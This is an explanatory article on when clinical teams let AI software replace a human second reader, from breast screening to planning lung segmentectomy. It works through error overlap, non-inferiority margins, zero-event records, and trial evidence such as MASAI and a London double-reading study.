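# When clinical teams let AI replace the second reader: criteria, records and evidence, from screening to surgical planning

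## What does a second reader do, and what does it mean to work without one?

In many parts of medicine, a second qualified person checks a finding before anyone acts on it. In radiology and pathology, a reader is someone who interprets an image, a tissue specimen or a record and gives a finding. In double reading, two readers interpret the same case, usually independently, before the decision. A service can keep the second reader's check, drop it or hand it over to artificial intelligence (AI). AI software now produces the same kind of findings, so it can count as a reader too.

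Breast screening is the best-documented case. A woman without symptoms has a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and two readers each decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, many programmes use arbitration, in which one or more further readers decide. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* describes two readers plus an arbiter as the European standard and single reading as the norm in the United States, so a service with one reader is not unusual.

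The role of a second reader is less settled in lung surgery. In a segmentectomy, the surgeon removes one segment of a lung lobe and spares the rest. The surgeon must find and divide the arteries, veins and airways that serve that segment, and their branching differs from patient to patient. Many surgeons therefore plan on a 3D model made from a CT scan by segmentation, the outlining of each vessel, airway and tumour. Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Patients-specific virtual surgical navigation for lung segmentectomy* that an algorithm built the models for 34 patients at two Korean hospitals, and that a thoracic surgeon and a radiologist jointly reviewed them for anatomical plausibility. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term efficacy evaluation of artificial intelligence-based three-dimensional reconstruction of chest CT*, describe 134 patients at a Chinese hospital whose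 models came from fully automated software. During the operation, an assistant rotated the model on a screen at the chief surgeon's request, and the surgeon used it to locate the segment's vessels and airways. The methods section doesn't mention anyone comparing the model with the scan. Someone may well have done so without it being reported, because the paper is about operating time and blood loss, but a paper on breast screening would almost certainly state how many people read each mammogram.

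### Scoring a reader

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 screening examinations in the southern Netherlands. Two radiologists read each examination without seeing each other's opinion, and the programme recalled every woman either radiologist wanted to recall. The bottom right-hand counts below are calculated from theirs by subtraction.

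| | Cancer | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 704 | 2,858 | 3,562 |
| Not recalled | 162 | 95,289 | 95,451 |
| Total | 866 | 98,147 | 99,013 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the programme recalled: 704 of 866, or 81%. The other 162 had interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the programme did not recall: 95,289 of 98,147, or 97.1%. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who had cancer, 19.8%, and the negative predictive value is the share of women not recalled who did not have cancer, 99.8%.

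Predictive values depend heavily on how common the disease is. A programme that recalled nobody would have given a correct all-clear to 99.1% of these women. A claim that an algorithm's negative results are more than 99% reliable therefore means very little in screening unless its sensitivity is also reported.

All four figures also depend on the reference standard, the best available truth against which readers are scored. For women recalled by the Dutch programme, this was the hospital work-up, including any biopsy or surgery. For everyone else, two years without a diagnosis counted as no cancer. A slow-growing tumour that both radiologists missed and nobody found in those two years is therefore recorded in the table as a correct all-clear.

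An algorithm usually gives a score, and the team or the maker sets the operating point, the threshold at which the software flags a case. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms, so a sensitivity figure needs to be reported with its threshold. In *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of 13 studies, Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026) tabulate a Danish simulation in which the same software replaced one of two readers at two thresholds. At a threshold of 9.57, on a scale that ends at 10, the reader and software together found 5.53 cancers per 1,000 women and recalled 3.36% of women. At 9.71, they found 5.13 per 1,000 and recalled 2.71%.

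Sensitivity and specificity mean something different in surgical planning. Mank, Thabit and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based pulmonary vessel segmentation*, trained software in Rotterdam to outline the lung's arteries and veins, and report sensitivities of 0.84 to 0.86 with a specificity of 0.99. These figures are proportions of points in the image, not of patients. Most of a chest scan is not vessel, so high specificity is easy to achieve. A sensitivity of 0.85 doesn't show whether the software missed scattered tiny branches or the one artery that the surgeon is about to divide. The software differed most from the hand-drawn outlines at the outermost branches and at the hilum, where the vessels enter the lung. For planning, Mank and colleagues consider the hilar and larger arterial branches more important than the outer ones. Some of the difference at the hilum may be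 harmless, because the person drawing often had to include extra tissue there to keep the vessels connected.

### What the second check is for

The obvious purpose of a second reader is to catch cancers the first reader missed. In the Dutch programme, the first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers added 612 recalls and 82 cancers, with between six and seven false alarms per extra cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first readers. The invasive tumours among the 82 were more often of low grade, and Coolen and colleagues concede that some small, slow-growing cancers might never have harmed the woman. They also caution that their radiologists knew a colleague would look as well, and might read differently without a second reader. The first readers found the 616 cancers while working in pairs, so a radiologist working alone could do better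 or worse.

The gain also depends on error overlap, which is how often two readers make mistakes on the same cases. If both miss the same tumours, they find no more cancers together than either would alone.

Reducing false alarms is a separate job, done by arbitration. The Dutch programme did not arbitrate disagreements between its radiologists, so a second reader there could only add recalls. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) covers two years of consensus meetings at a Northern Irish unit, which discussed 815 women whose readers had disagreed. The unit recalled 312 of them, found 40 cancers in that group, and returned the other 503 to routine screening. A breast unit in Bath discusses both agreed and disputed recalls at its weekly meeting. *Arbitration/consensus meeting, is it worth it?* (Frost, Dalgleish and colleagues) reports that the unit discussed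 395 patients over 18 months and recalled 212 of them, but not the other 183.

Second checks also spread responsibility and train staff, benefits that a count of cancers doesn't measure. A radiologist who approves a report alone is responsible for all of it, but when two readers and a meeting reach a decision, the service shares that responsibility. In the Dutch programme, a supervising radiologist reviewed the recall decisions every six weeks with the mammographers, the staff who take the images. The supervisor also looked again at mammograms that a mammographer had marked as suspicious and both radiologists had passed, which led to 22 more recalls and found six more cancers, all included in the table above. Gleeson, Revel and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, worry that when software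 takes over the supervisor's second look, trainees get the answer without the explanation and may later lack the knowledge to challenge a wrong one.

### Forms of checking

The value of a second opinion depends partly on whether the second reader knows the first reader's opinion. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, used records of 1.1 million women in England, where readers can choose to have the computer hide the earlier opinion. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman at her first screen, the probability that the second reader agreed was 74.7% if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had passed the woman, hiding the opinion made practically no difference to the probability that the second reader would recall her (2.32% against 2.33%).

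Second readers therefore seem more likely to recall a woman when they can see that a colleague has done so, and a recall that both readers agree on usually skips arbitration. The effect is modest, and the study was observational. First readers also recalled fewer women in the masked group, although they had no earlier opinion to see, so differences between screening centres probably explain part of the lower recall rate under masking. But the direction of the effect makes sense, and it would apply equally to a person who sees an algorithm's opinion first.

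Outside screening, the checker often starts from finished work. Before major cancer surgery, a second pathologist may re-examine the slides, sometimes already knowing the first diagnosis. In radiotherapy, a colleague reviews the contours, the outlines already drawn on the scan to set where the radiation will go. In a multidisciplinary meeting, surgeons, radiologists, pathologists and oncologists go through the case together. They are good at noticing when a biopsy and a scan do not match, but have little time to re-measure anything.

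The Korean review of lung models was also a check on finished work, and this kind of check has a weakness particular to 3D models. If the software leaves out an artery, there is no gap on the screen, and the model looks like a lung with one fewer artery. The reviewer has to go back to the CT scan to notice the omission.

Automation in surgery raises a further difficulty, because building a model by hand requires a person to read the scan. *Three-Dimensional Bronchovascular Modelling in Sublobar Pulmonary Resection* lists manual correction of errors among the ordinary steps, and *Three‐dimensional lung reconstructions for the localization of lung nodules to be resected* describes free software that requires good knowledge of anatomy on CT "without needing specific skills in radiology". In Rotterdam, one person drew the vessels for the training set and a cardiothoracic surgeon verified every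 drawing. The automatic method cut the work from about an hour and a half to under five minutes by removing the time a person spent going through the scan. If nobody then checks the result, the team has gone from one or two human readings of the vessels to none, although it may think of the change as a faster way of drawing.

### Four arrangements of people and AI

The useful question about any arrangement is what its decision basis is: the finding or prediction on which the clinical action actually rests.

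| Arrangement | Who sees what, in which order | Decision basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI as an aid beside a reader | A person reads the image with the AI's marks on screen, or reads first and then opens them | The person's finding |
| AI in place of the second reader | One person and the algorithm each read the case; people arbitrate disagreements | The finding on which the two agree, otherwise the arbiter's |
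| Triage by AI | The algorithm scores every case first, and the score decides how many people read it | The finding of whoever reads it |
| Autonomous reading | The algorithm alone reads the case | The algorithm's finding |

People often confuse software that helps a reader with software that replaces one, partly because "second reader" is used for both. Gleeson and colleagues call AI a "second reader" when a radiologist reads the scan and then switches the software on, so the software is an aid and replaces no one. In breast screening, the same phrase usually means that the software has replaced a human reader. *Human AI Teaming for Coronary CT Angiography Assessment* (Andre, Fortner and colleagues, 2023) also calls its software a second reader, although the software filled in the table of narrowed heart arteries first and a doctor then reviewed and corrected the entries.

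The arrangements in the table have variants that change the basis for the decision. In most of the studies reviewed by Sossavi and colleagues in which AI replaces the second reader, a human arbiter settles disagreements, but some studies simulate a rule under which a positive finding from either the radiologist or the algorithm is enough for recall. Under that rule, a woman can be recalled on the algorithm's finding alone, even if the only radiologist would have sent her home.

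Triage varies even more. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Mammograms scored 1 to 7 went to one reader without AI marks, those scored 8 or 9 to one reader with marks, and those scored 10 to two readers with marks. For the top 1% of scores, the radiologist recalled the woman unless the alarm was obviously false. Other schemes called triage automatically clear examinations with low scores, which left between 20% and 70% of examinations unread by a human in the reviewed studies. In another Danish simulation, the software also automatically recalled women with the highest scores, so it read both the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring examinations autonomously.

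Official advice depends on these distinctions. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (July 2026 printing) suggest adding AI support to double reading, but suggest against replacing double reading with one reader supported by AI. Both recommendations are conditional and rest on evidence of very low certainty.

### Why "a human is in the loop" does not settle it

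"Human in the loop" means that a person stands somewhere between the algorithm's output and the action. Two surgeons might receive the same AI-made lung model. One opens it, sees nothing odd and plans the operation on it. The other scrolls through the CT scan and follows every artery, vein and airway near the tumour before trusting the model. Both are in the loop, and the operation note could read the same for both. But the decision basis is the algorithm's segmentation for the first surgeon, and a personal reading of the scan, with the model as an aid, for the second.

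Time may not explain the difference between them. In the trial described in *3D printing in anatomical lung segmentectomies*, surgeons routinely had the digital model several days before the operation. Whether a surgeon uses those days to compare the model with the scan depends on habit and on what the team asks for.

The heart study shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a reader checked the AI's entries or simply accepted them. Andre and colleagues randomly assigned 120 patients to ordinary assessment or to assessment that began with the AI's entries. The median time to assess the arteries fell from 195 to 142.5 seconds with AI. A more experienced third reader then reviewed every report and changed 8 of 60 in the AI group and 10 of 60 in the other, so the faster assessments did no visible harm in this small sample. But the first reader may have saved time by typing less or by looking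 less carefully, and the published comparison does not include how often that reader overruled the software. Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion when it is wrong, would also have shortened the assessments.

A team can also move from one arrangement to another without deciding to. Each device is authorised for an intended use, meaning the task, patients and users its maker specifies. Gleeson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most commercial software in their field had been validated as a concurrent or second reader, and that none was licensed as a first reader whose results the radiologist merely checks. They still expected that younger radiologists on call might use it as a first reader and base their reports on its findings.

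## How do one person and one algorithm compare with two people, in numbers?

The simplest rule for two readers is to act if either flags the case, so the pair misses a cancer only when both readers miss it. Suppose each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and so misses 20 of every 100 cancers. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, the second reader finds 80% of the 20 cancers the first missed, or 16. Together they find 96 of the 100.

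Some tumours are hard for everybody, so real pairs fall short of this. A correlation, written ρ, measures the shortfall. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when both readers miss the same cancers. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, give the general formula. For readers with sensitivities S₁ and S₂, it comes to:

pair sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂) − ρ√[S₁(1 − S₁) × S₂(1 − S₂)]

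When each reader alone finds 80%, the part of the formula before ρ is 0.96 and the square root is 0.16. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair finds 0.96 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.88, or 88%. With a correlation of 1, the pair finds 80%, the same as one reader alone.

For false alarms, overlap is an advantage. The pair clears a healthy person only if both readers do, so two readers who raise the same false alarms trouble fewer people than two who raise different ones. If T₁ and T₂ are the specificities:

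pair specificity = T₁T₂ + ρ√[T₁(1 − T₁) × T₂(1 − T₂)]

The table applies both formulas to 10,000 people, of whom 100 (1%) have cancer. Each reader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%.

| | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80 | 20 | 297 |
| Two readers, ρ = 0 | 96 | 4 | 585 |
| Two readers, ρ = 0.5 | 88 | 12 | 441 |
| Two readers, ρ = 1 | 80 | 20 | 297 |

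In practice, the correlation for misses and the correlation for false alarms can differ. Fanshawe and colleagues report on 1,309 patients who each had two results from a test for blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. The first test was positive in 9 of the 10 patients who had cancer. The second test also missed the one cancer that the first had missed, so sensitivity stayed at 90%, while 48 more people without cancer had a positive result. Two independent tests of that quality would together catch 99% of cancers, and two with a correlation of 0.5 would catch 94.5%. Ten cancers are too few for a firm estimate.

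Human readers in the Dutch screening programme had the same shortfall on a larger scale. Based on the counts that Coolen and colleagues published, the first readers found 71% of the known cancers, and the two radiologists together found 81%. A second reader who was just as good, and whose misses were independent of the first reader's, would have brought the pair to 92%.

Whether the second reader is a person or an algorithm, how much its errors overlap with the first reader's matters as much as its own accuracy. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of 100 cancers and could be paired with either of two algorithms. Algorithm A finds 85, but only 7 of the 20 she misses. Algorithm B finds 75, including 12 of those 20. She and A together find 87 cancers, while she and B find 92, although A is more accurate by itself. A team choosing between an algorithm and a second human should therefore ask how many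 of the first reader's misses each would catch.

Most services don't act on every flag, because of the false alarms. *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022) gives an idea of how much a human check on the flags helps. Radiologists reading alone had an average sensitivity of 66%. Also acting on every AI flag raised sensitivity by 14 percentage points and lowered specificity by 10. When another radiologist accepted or rejected each flag, sensitivity rose by 12 points and specificity fell by only 3.

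Arbitration also makes a replacement harder to simulate from old records. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* combined the first reader's past decisions with an AI's on 275,900 mammograms. Where the two disagreed, the simulation used the original arbitration decision. If the two original readers had agreed, there often was no arbitration decision, so the simulation used the second reader's opinion, which was the same as the first's. In those cases, a cancer that both readers had missed still counted as missed even if the AI flagged it. This kind of simulation therefore can't measure how much an AI would help find cancers that both readers miss, which is where a different kind of reader would be most useful.

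### Measuring the overlap

To measure overlap, a team needs both readers' findings on the same cases. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe an audit of this kind. They wrote it for clinicians working with language models, but the steps suit images just as well. The team records the clinician's finding before anyone reveals the AI's. It runs a fixed version of the AI on the same information, scores both against a reference standard, and counts the cases in four groups. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

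| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the AI in 75. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in about 7 cases. They are both wrong in 15, or 2.1 times as many. Amoei and colleagues suggest, for example, refusing the AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected if errors were independent, with a lower limit for cases where an error would do serious harm.

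That limit is very hard to apply. By the paper's calculations, a pair with truly independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000 at these error rates. The ratio can also make a useful partner look bad. In the example, the AI catches 80 of the clinician's 95 errors, a result many departments would welcome.

Two human readers would probably fail the test too. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, published paired decisions from the English screening programme, made by readers who could not see each other's opinion. The women included 6,856 whose cancer was found at that screen, before the next one or at the next one. Both readers had decided against recalling 2,925 of them, or 43%. If the readers' misses had been independent, both would have missed 23%. The observed rate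 is 1.9 times that, and the correlation between their misses works out at 0.80.

Some of those tumours were too small to see at the time, or not there yet, and counting them inflates the overlap. The 2,504 cancers found only at the next screen are the most likely to have been invisible or absent. Leaving them out, on the generous assumption that both readers had passed every one, lowers the correlation to 0.46. It changes the second reader's contribution even more, from flagging about one in eight of the cancers that the first reader had passed to flagging about half. Either way, the second human is well short of independent of the first, and an algorithm has to match that partial independence. A team can test whether it does by scoring the algorithm and a second human on the same cancers that the first reader missed.

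Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these counts. In the English data, the two readers agreed on 97% of women who had been screened before, mostly because both passed healthy women. Cohen's kappa, a popular statistic that corrects for chance agreement, can also be misleading. At a first screen, readers agreed less often on women with cancer than on women without (90% against 94%), yet kappa was higher for the women with cancer (79 against 59, on a scale where 100 is perfect). Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable where the outcome is rare. The correlation in the formulas above has the same weakness, since it nearly equals kappa when two readers flag equally often. An audit should therefore report the four counts, separately for people with and without the disease.

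The number of cancers the first reader missed limits the precision of such an audit. In a programme with seven or eight cancers per 1,000 women, 1,000 mammograms may contain only one or two that the first reader missed. A team can instead collect known cancers from past years, provided it doesn't pick only those that were easy to find.

There is some direct evidence that the cancers radiologists miss are also harder for algorithms to detect. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, had specialists review the earlier mammograms of 729 Australian women with cancer. The specialists judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible on a mammogram that two radiologists had cleared. Two AI models detected 83% and 80% of these missed cancers, compared with 90% and 87% of the others.

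Jiang and colleagues make the doubtful inference that adding AI to two readers could catch more than 80% of the cancers that double reading now misses. Their better model also detected 89% of the cancers that the specialists could not see on the earlier mammogram even in hindsight, which suggests that the models were scored on the later mammogram, when the tumour had grown. If so, the study shows that the kinds of tumour radiologists overlook are somewhat harder for AI too, but it does not show how many the AI would have caught in time.

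Amoei and colleagues suggest repeating the audit with clinicians using the AI, because overlap can grow once either party sees the other's answer. In a trial they cite, a language model reproduced all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

### How much worse is acceptable?

Studies that remove a human reader often test only whether the result is not much worse than current practice. The investigators must define "much worse" beforehand by setting a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they will accept.

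Suppose two readers have a sensitivity of 80%, and the non-inferiority margin is five percentage points. A trial of one reader with AI finds a sensitivity of 79%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of four points to a gain of two. One reader with AI is non-inferior, because even the worst plausible loss is smaller than five points. A smaller trial might also find 79%, but with an interval from a loss of eight points to a gain of six. That result would be inconclusive, because the loss could be larger than the margin. If a very large trial had an interval from a loss of four points to a loss of two, one reader with AI would be non-inferior and also clearly worse. "Non-inferior" means that the loss is within the margin, so the term is of little use unless the margin is stated.

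Margins can be absolute or relative, and the choice makes a large difference for rare outcomes. The Dutch programme had 162 interval cancers among 99,013 examinations, or 1.6 per 1,000. Even an absolute margin of one extra interval cancer per 1,000 would allow 99 more, a rise of about 60%, while a relative margin of 20% would allow 32 more. A relative margin tightens automatically if the outcome is rarer than the investigators expected, but the trial then needs more patients. For common outcomes, a small relative margin can allow a large absolute loss. For example, a 10% relative loss from a sensitivity of 80% is eight percentage points.

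How large a loss is tolerable also depends on what happens after an error. A woman who is wrongly recalled from screening goes to hospital for more tests. Of the 612 women recalled only by the Dutch second readers, 69% had imaging and no biopsy. A missed cancer is much more serious, but the woman may notice a lump or return for her next screen, and some missed tumours are still treatable by then. The last chance to catch an error in a surgical plan is during the operation, when the surgeon may notice that the anatomy doesn't match the plan. If the surgeon divides the wrong artery because of the error, nobody can undo it.

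The same percentage-point change can also affect different numbers of people. If one woman in 100 has cancer, a loss of one percentage point in sensitivity means one more missed cancer per 10,000 women screened. A rise of one percentage point in seriously wrong surgical plans means 100 more per 10,000 patients, because every patient has a plan. A margin that is reasonable for a recall decision could therefore be dangerously wide for an irreversible operation. For surgery, it also makes sense to set the margin on errors that could change the operation rather than on average accuracy, which can improve even as dangerous errors become more frequent.

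Ruling out a small rise in errors takes a large trial. Suppose a serious planning error normally affects 1% of operations and a team wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point. If the two arrangements were equally safe, the trial would need about 1,550 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of doing so. Ruling out a rise of half a point would take four times as many. The Korean and Chinese studies of AI-made lung models had 34 and 134 patients.

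### What a clean record proves

Without such a trial, a team may point to its own experience, such as 200 plans with no second check and no errors. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned surgeons about this kind of evidence in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were reporting series with no complications. If an event has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/n.

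The rule comes from the chance of getting n correct plans in a row, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. The upper limit is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 200 flawless plans, the limit is 1.5%. A team whose software gets three plans in every 200 seriously wrong has about a 5% chance of seeing no such errors in its first 200. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the team would need 3,000 flawless plans.

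*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hospital that gives up a safety check to save resources, much as a team does when it drops its second reader. The hospital is short of beds with heart monitors, so it puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. Nothing has gone wrong in 100 patients, but by the rule, the true rate of harm could still be 3%. That may be far too high to accept when the precaution requires only a monitored bed.

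*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, for drug side effects, that the rule also applies to subgroups. The limit is higher in a subgroup because it contains fewer patients. If 40 of the 200 patients had unusual lung arteries, the absence of recorded errors among those 40 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 7.5% in such patients. The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed an error. If no one compared the 3D models with the scans, the team has 200 operations without a recognised problem, which is weaker evidence than 200 correct plans. If the maker updated the software after the first 150 operations, only the last 50 are evidence about the current version.

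But 1.5% is an upper limit, and the real rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can lead to poor decisions later. If a team compares two arrangements by their upper limits, the one with the shorter record looks more dangerous simply because fewer patients have had it. The paper recommends starting from what is already known about the risk, such as evidence from similar software or other hospitals, and accounting for the full range of uncertainty in the decision. This is better if the earlier evidence is relevant, but a team that likes its software may be too willing to count evidence as relevant.

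### When the model is bad

Accuracy studies usually test a model that works. A team also needs to know what would happen if the model stopped working, which depends on how people and AI are combined. *The Framework That Survives Bad Models* (Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the drug company Novartis, using past readings of spinal X-rays to compare two human readers with two ways of bringing in AI. The X-rays came from two trials of a treatment for inflammatory arthritis of the spine. Readers score 24 corners of the vertebrae from 0 (normal) to 3 (fused by a bridge of bone), for a total of 0 to 72 points per patient.

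In one design, the AI is an independent reader. One person and the AI each score the X-rays, an arbiter joins if they disagree, and the AI's score counts towards the final result. In the other, the AI is a supporting reader. If it agrees with the first person, that person's score stands. If it disagrees, a second person reads the X-rays, and an arbiter settles any disagreement between the two people. The AI's score never enters the result. With a trained model of moderate accuracy, the shares of patients needing more human work were:

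| Design | Second human reader | Arbitration |
|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 100% | 48.92% |
| AI as independent reader | 0% | 59.83% |
| AI as supporting reader | 59.83% | 39.17% |

The AI and the first reader disagreed on 59.83% of patients. In the independent design, an arbiter reviews all of these cases, while in the supporting design a second reader reviews them first. The independent design is by far the cheapest if an arbitration costs no more than a second reading. But arbiters are often more senior, so an arbitration may cost more. By these figures, the supporting design becomes cheaper than the independent one once an arbitration costs about 2.9 times as much as a second reading.

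With the trained model, all three designs gave a mean score of about 10 points. Chen and colleagues then replaced the model with one that gave every corner a random score from 0 to 3. The mean in the independent design nearly doubled, to 18.90. A random model averages 36 points per patient, and averaging 36 with two human scores of 10 gives 18.7, so the human scores reduced the error but did not remove it. In the supporting design, the random scores could not distort the result, but they disagreed with the first reader so often that the human workload returned to that of ordinary double reading.

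A less artificial test used the second trial, whose patients had much milder disease than those in the model's training data. More than 90% had a score of zero. In the treatment group, the mean score at the start was 0.74 points from the trial's own readers, 0.73 from the supporting design and 1.18 from the independent design. Every design still reproduced the trials' conclusion that the drug made no significant difference to the spinal score. That is weak reassurance, because adding errors to a measurement that shows no difference will rarely create one.

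Chen and colleagues recommend the supporting design for clinical trials, and their results support that for a model that is wrong at random. Their other bad model, which scored every corner as normal, is a harder problem. Because 81% of corners were normal, even the independent design stayed much closer to the human result with this model than with the random one. But the model's score also matches that of a first reader who has overlooked an abnormality, and in the supporting design the reading ends when the two scores match.

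In screening, nearly everyone is healthy, so the problem would be worse. If an AI failed and flagged nobody among the 10,000 people in the first table, a second person would see only the 377 people the first reader flagged, 80 of them with cancer. The AI's result would match the first reader's for the other 9,623, including the 20 whose cancer the first reader missed. The service would be back to single reading, but its workload figures would look excellent. A lung model with a missing artery fails in the same way, and if nobody has read the scan independently, there is no first reader's finding to compare with the model.

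## What happened when AI took the second reader's place in breast screening?

Four recent studies, covering more than 600,000 women, have tested AI in breast screening services that normally use two readers. In a Swedish trial and a study at two London centres, AI took over readings that a second person would otherwise have done. In the Scottish and German studies, two people still read every mammogram, so their evidence on dropping a reader is less direct. A much larger British trial has just begun.

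### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 before anyone read it, and only those that scored 10 went to two radiologists.

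Roughly one mammogram in ten gets the top score and a second reading, so 100 women need about 110 readings instead of 200, a cut of 45%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, reports a measured cut of 44%.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The investigators had set a relative non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the interval's upper limit was just below the resulting threshold of 1.20. In absolute terms, the margin allowed about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the result makes an excess of more than about 32 unlikely.

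The confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), a trade publication, nevertheless reported a 12% reduction as a finding. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 versus 89), fewer at stage T2 or above, which mostly means larger than 2 cm (38 versus 48), and fewer outside the slow-growing "luminal A" type (43 versus 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

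Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The benefit to the women is easy to overestimate, however. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. If all of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 had been about to cause symptoms before the next screen, interval cancers would have fallen by about the same amount. They fell by 0.21 per 1,000, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the upper end of the confidence interval as 0.70, half of 1.4.

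Most of the extra cancers were therefore probably slower-growing ones that the next screen might have found or that might never have harmed the woman. Adding 1.4 such cancers per 1,000 to the control group's screening results would raise its sensitivity from 74% to 78%, even with no fewer interval cancers. The position paper gives a more optimistic interpretation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening round should help to settle this. If AI found cancers early that would have surfaced anyway, fewer should turn up in the AI group in that round.

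MASAI also tested two changes together. The program removed the second reader from about nine mammograms in ten and marked suspicious spots on the highest-scoring ones. Dropping a reader may have caused some cancers to be missed on low-scoring mammograms while the marks helped readers find more on high-scoring ones, and the total number of cancers found can't separate the two effects. A service that dropped the second reader without using the marks would be running a scheme that MASAI didn't test.

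Nobody knows yet whether the scheme changes the number of women who die of breast cancer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies up to 2025, notes that no trial has reported mortality results, and that the only randomised evidence of increased detection comes from one country and one AI system. Other programmes may also have different recall rates to begin with. The Swedish radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, while the London centres in the next study recalled about 4%.

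The same AI product also changes from version to version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the program, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more of them would get two readers under MASAI's rules. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of the mammograms taken before an interval cancer, so the other 55% would have had one reader. The newer version looks at least as good, but the trial's results come from the older one.

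### A straight swap, with real arbitration

ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier Swedish study, came closer to simply replacing one reader with AI. Sossavi and colleagues tabulate its results for 55,581 examinations, each read by two radiologists and an AI program. One radiologist plus AI found 4.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 4.50 for the two radiologists, and recalled 2.80% of women, compared with 2.93%. Because the second radiologist still read every examination, the study couldn't show how the first would have read without a colleague.

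In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) had people arbitrate afresh because arbitration decisions were missing from old records. They used the mammograms of 50,000 women from two London centres, along with the original two readers' decisions. One arm of the study kept both readers' decisions, and the other replaced the second reader with a program made by Google.

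Whenever a case in either arm went to arbitration, two of 22 experienced readers reviewed it together and decided whether to recall the woman. They saw any earlier mammograms she had, along with both original readers' opinions in the human arm, or the first reader's opinion and the program's marks in the AI arm. They judged 8,732 cases in total. The program couldn't handle 8.7% of the women, for reasons such as breast implants or having more or fewer than the standard four images. After a few further exclusions, 45,602 women remained.

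Warren and colleagues counted every cancer found within 39 months, including those found at the next screen three years later. Sensitivity therefore looks low, at 48.0% for two people and 49.2% for one person plus AI. Specificity was 96.5% and 96.8%, respectively. The confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity ran from a loss of 0.7 percentage points to a gain of 3.2, well inside the margin of five points.

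The study used the same five-point margin for specificity, where it is far too generous. The arrangement could have passed even if false alarms had risen from 3.5% to 8.5% of women without cancer. No such rise occurred, and the paper acknowledges that a tighter margin would have been possible.

The number of readings halved among the women whose mammograms the program could read. Across all women, including those who would still need two human readers, it fell by 46%. Arbitrations increased, and by how much depended on the centre's rules:

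| | Centre 1 | Centre 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that go to arbitration | Disagreements only | Every case that either reader wants to recall |
| Arbitrations with two people | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations with one person and AI | 2,158 (up 142%) | 3,125 (up 22%) |
| Readings saved per extra arbitration | 18 | 40 |

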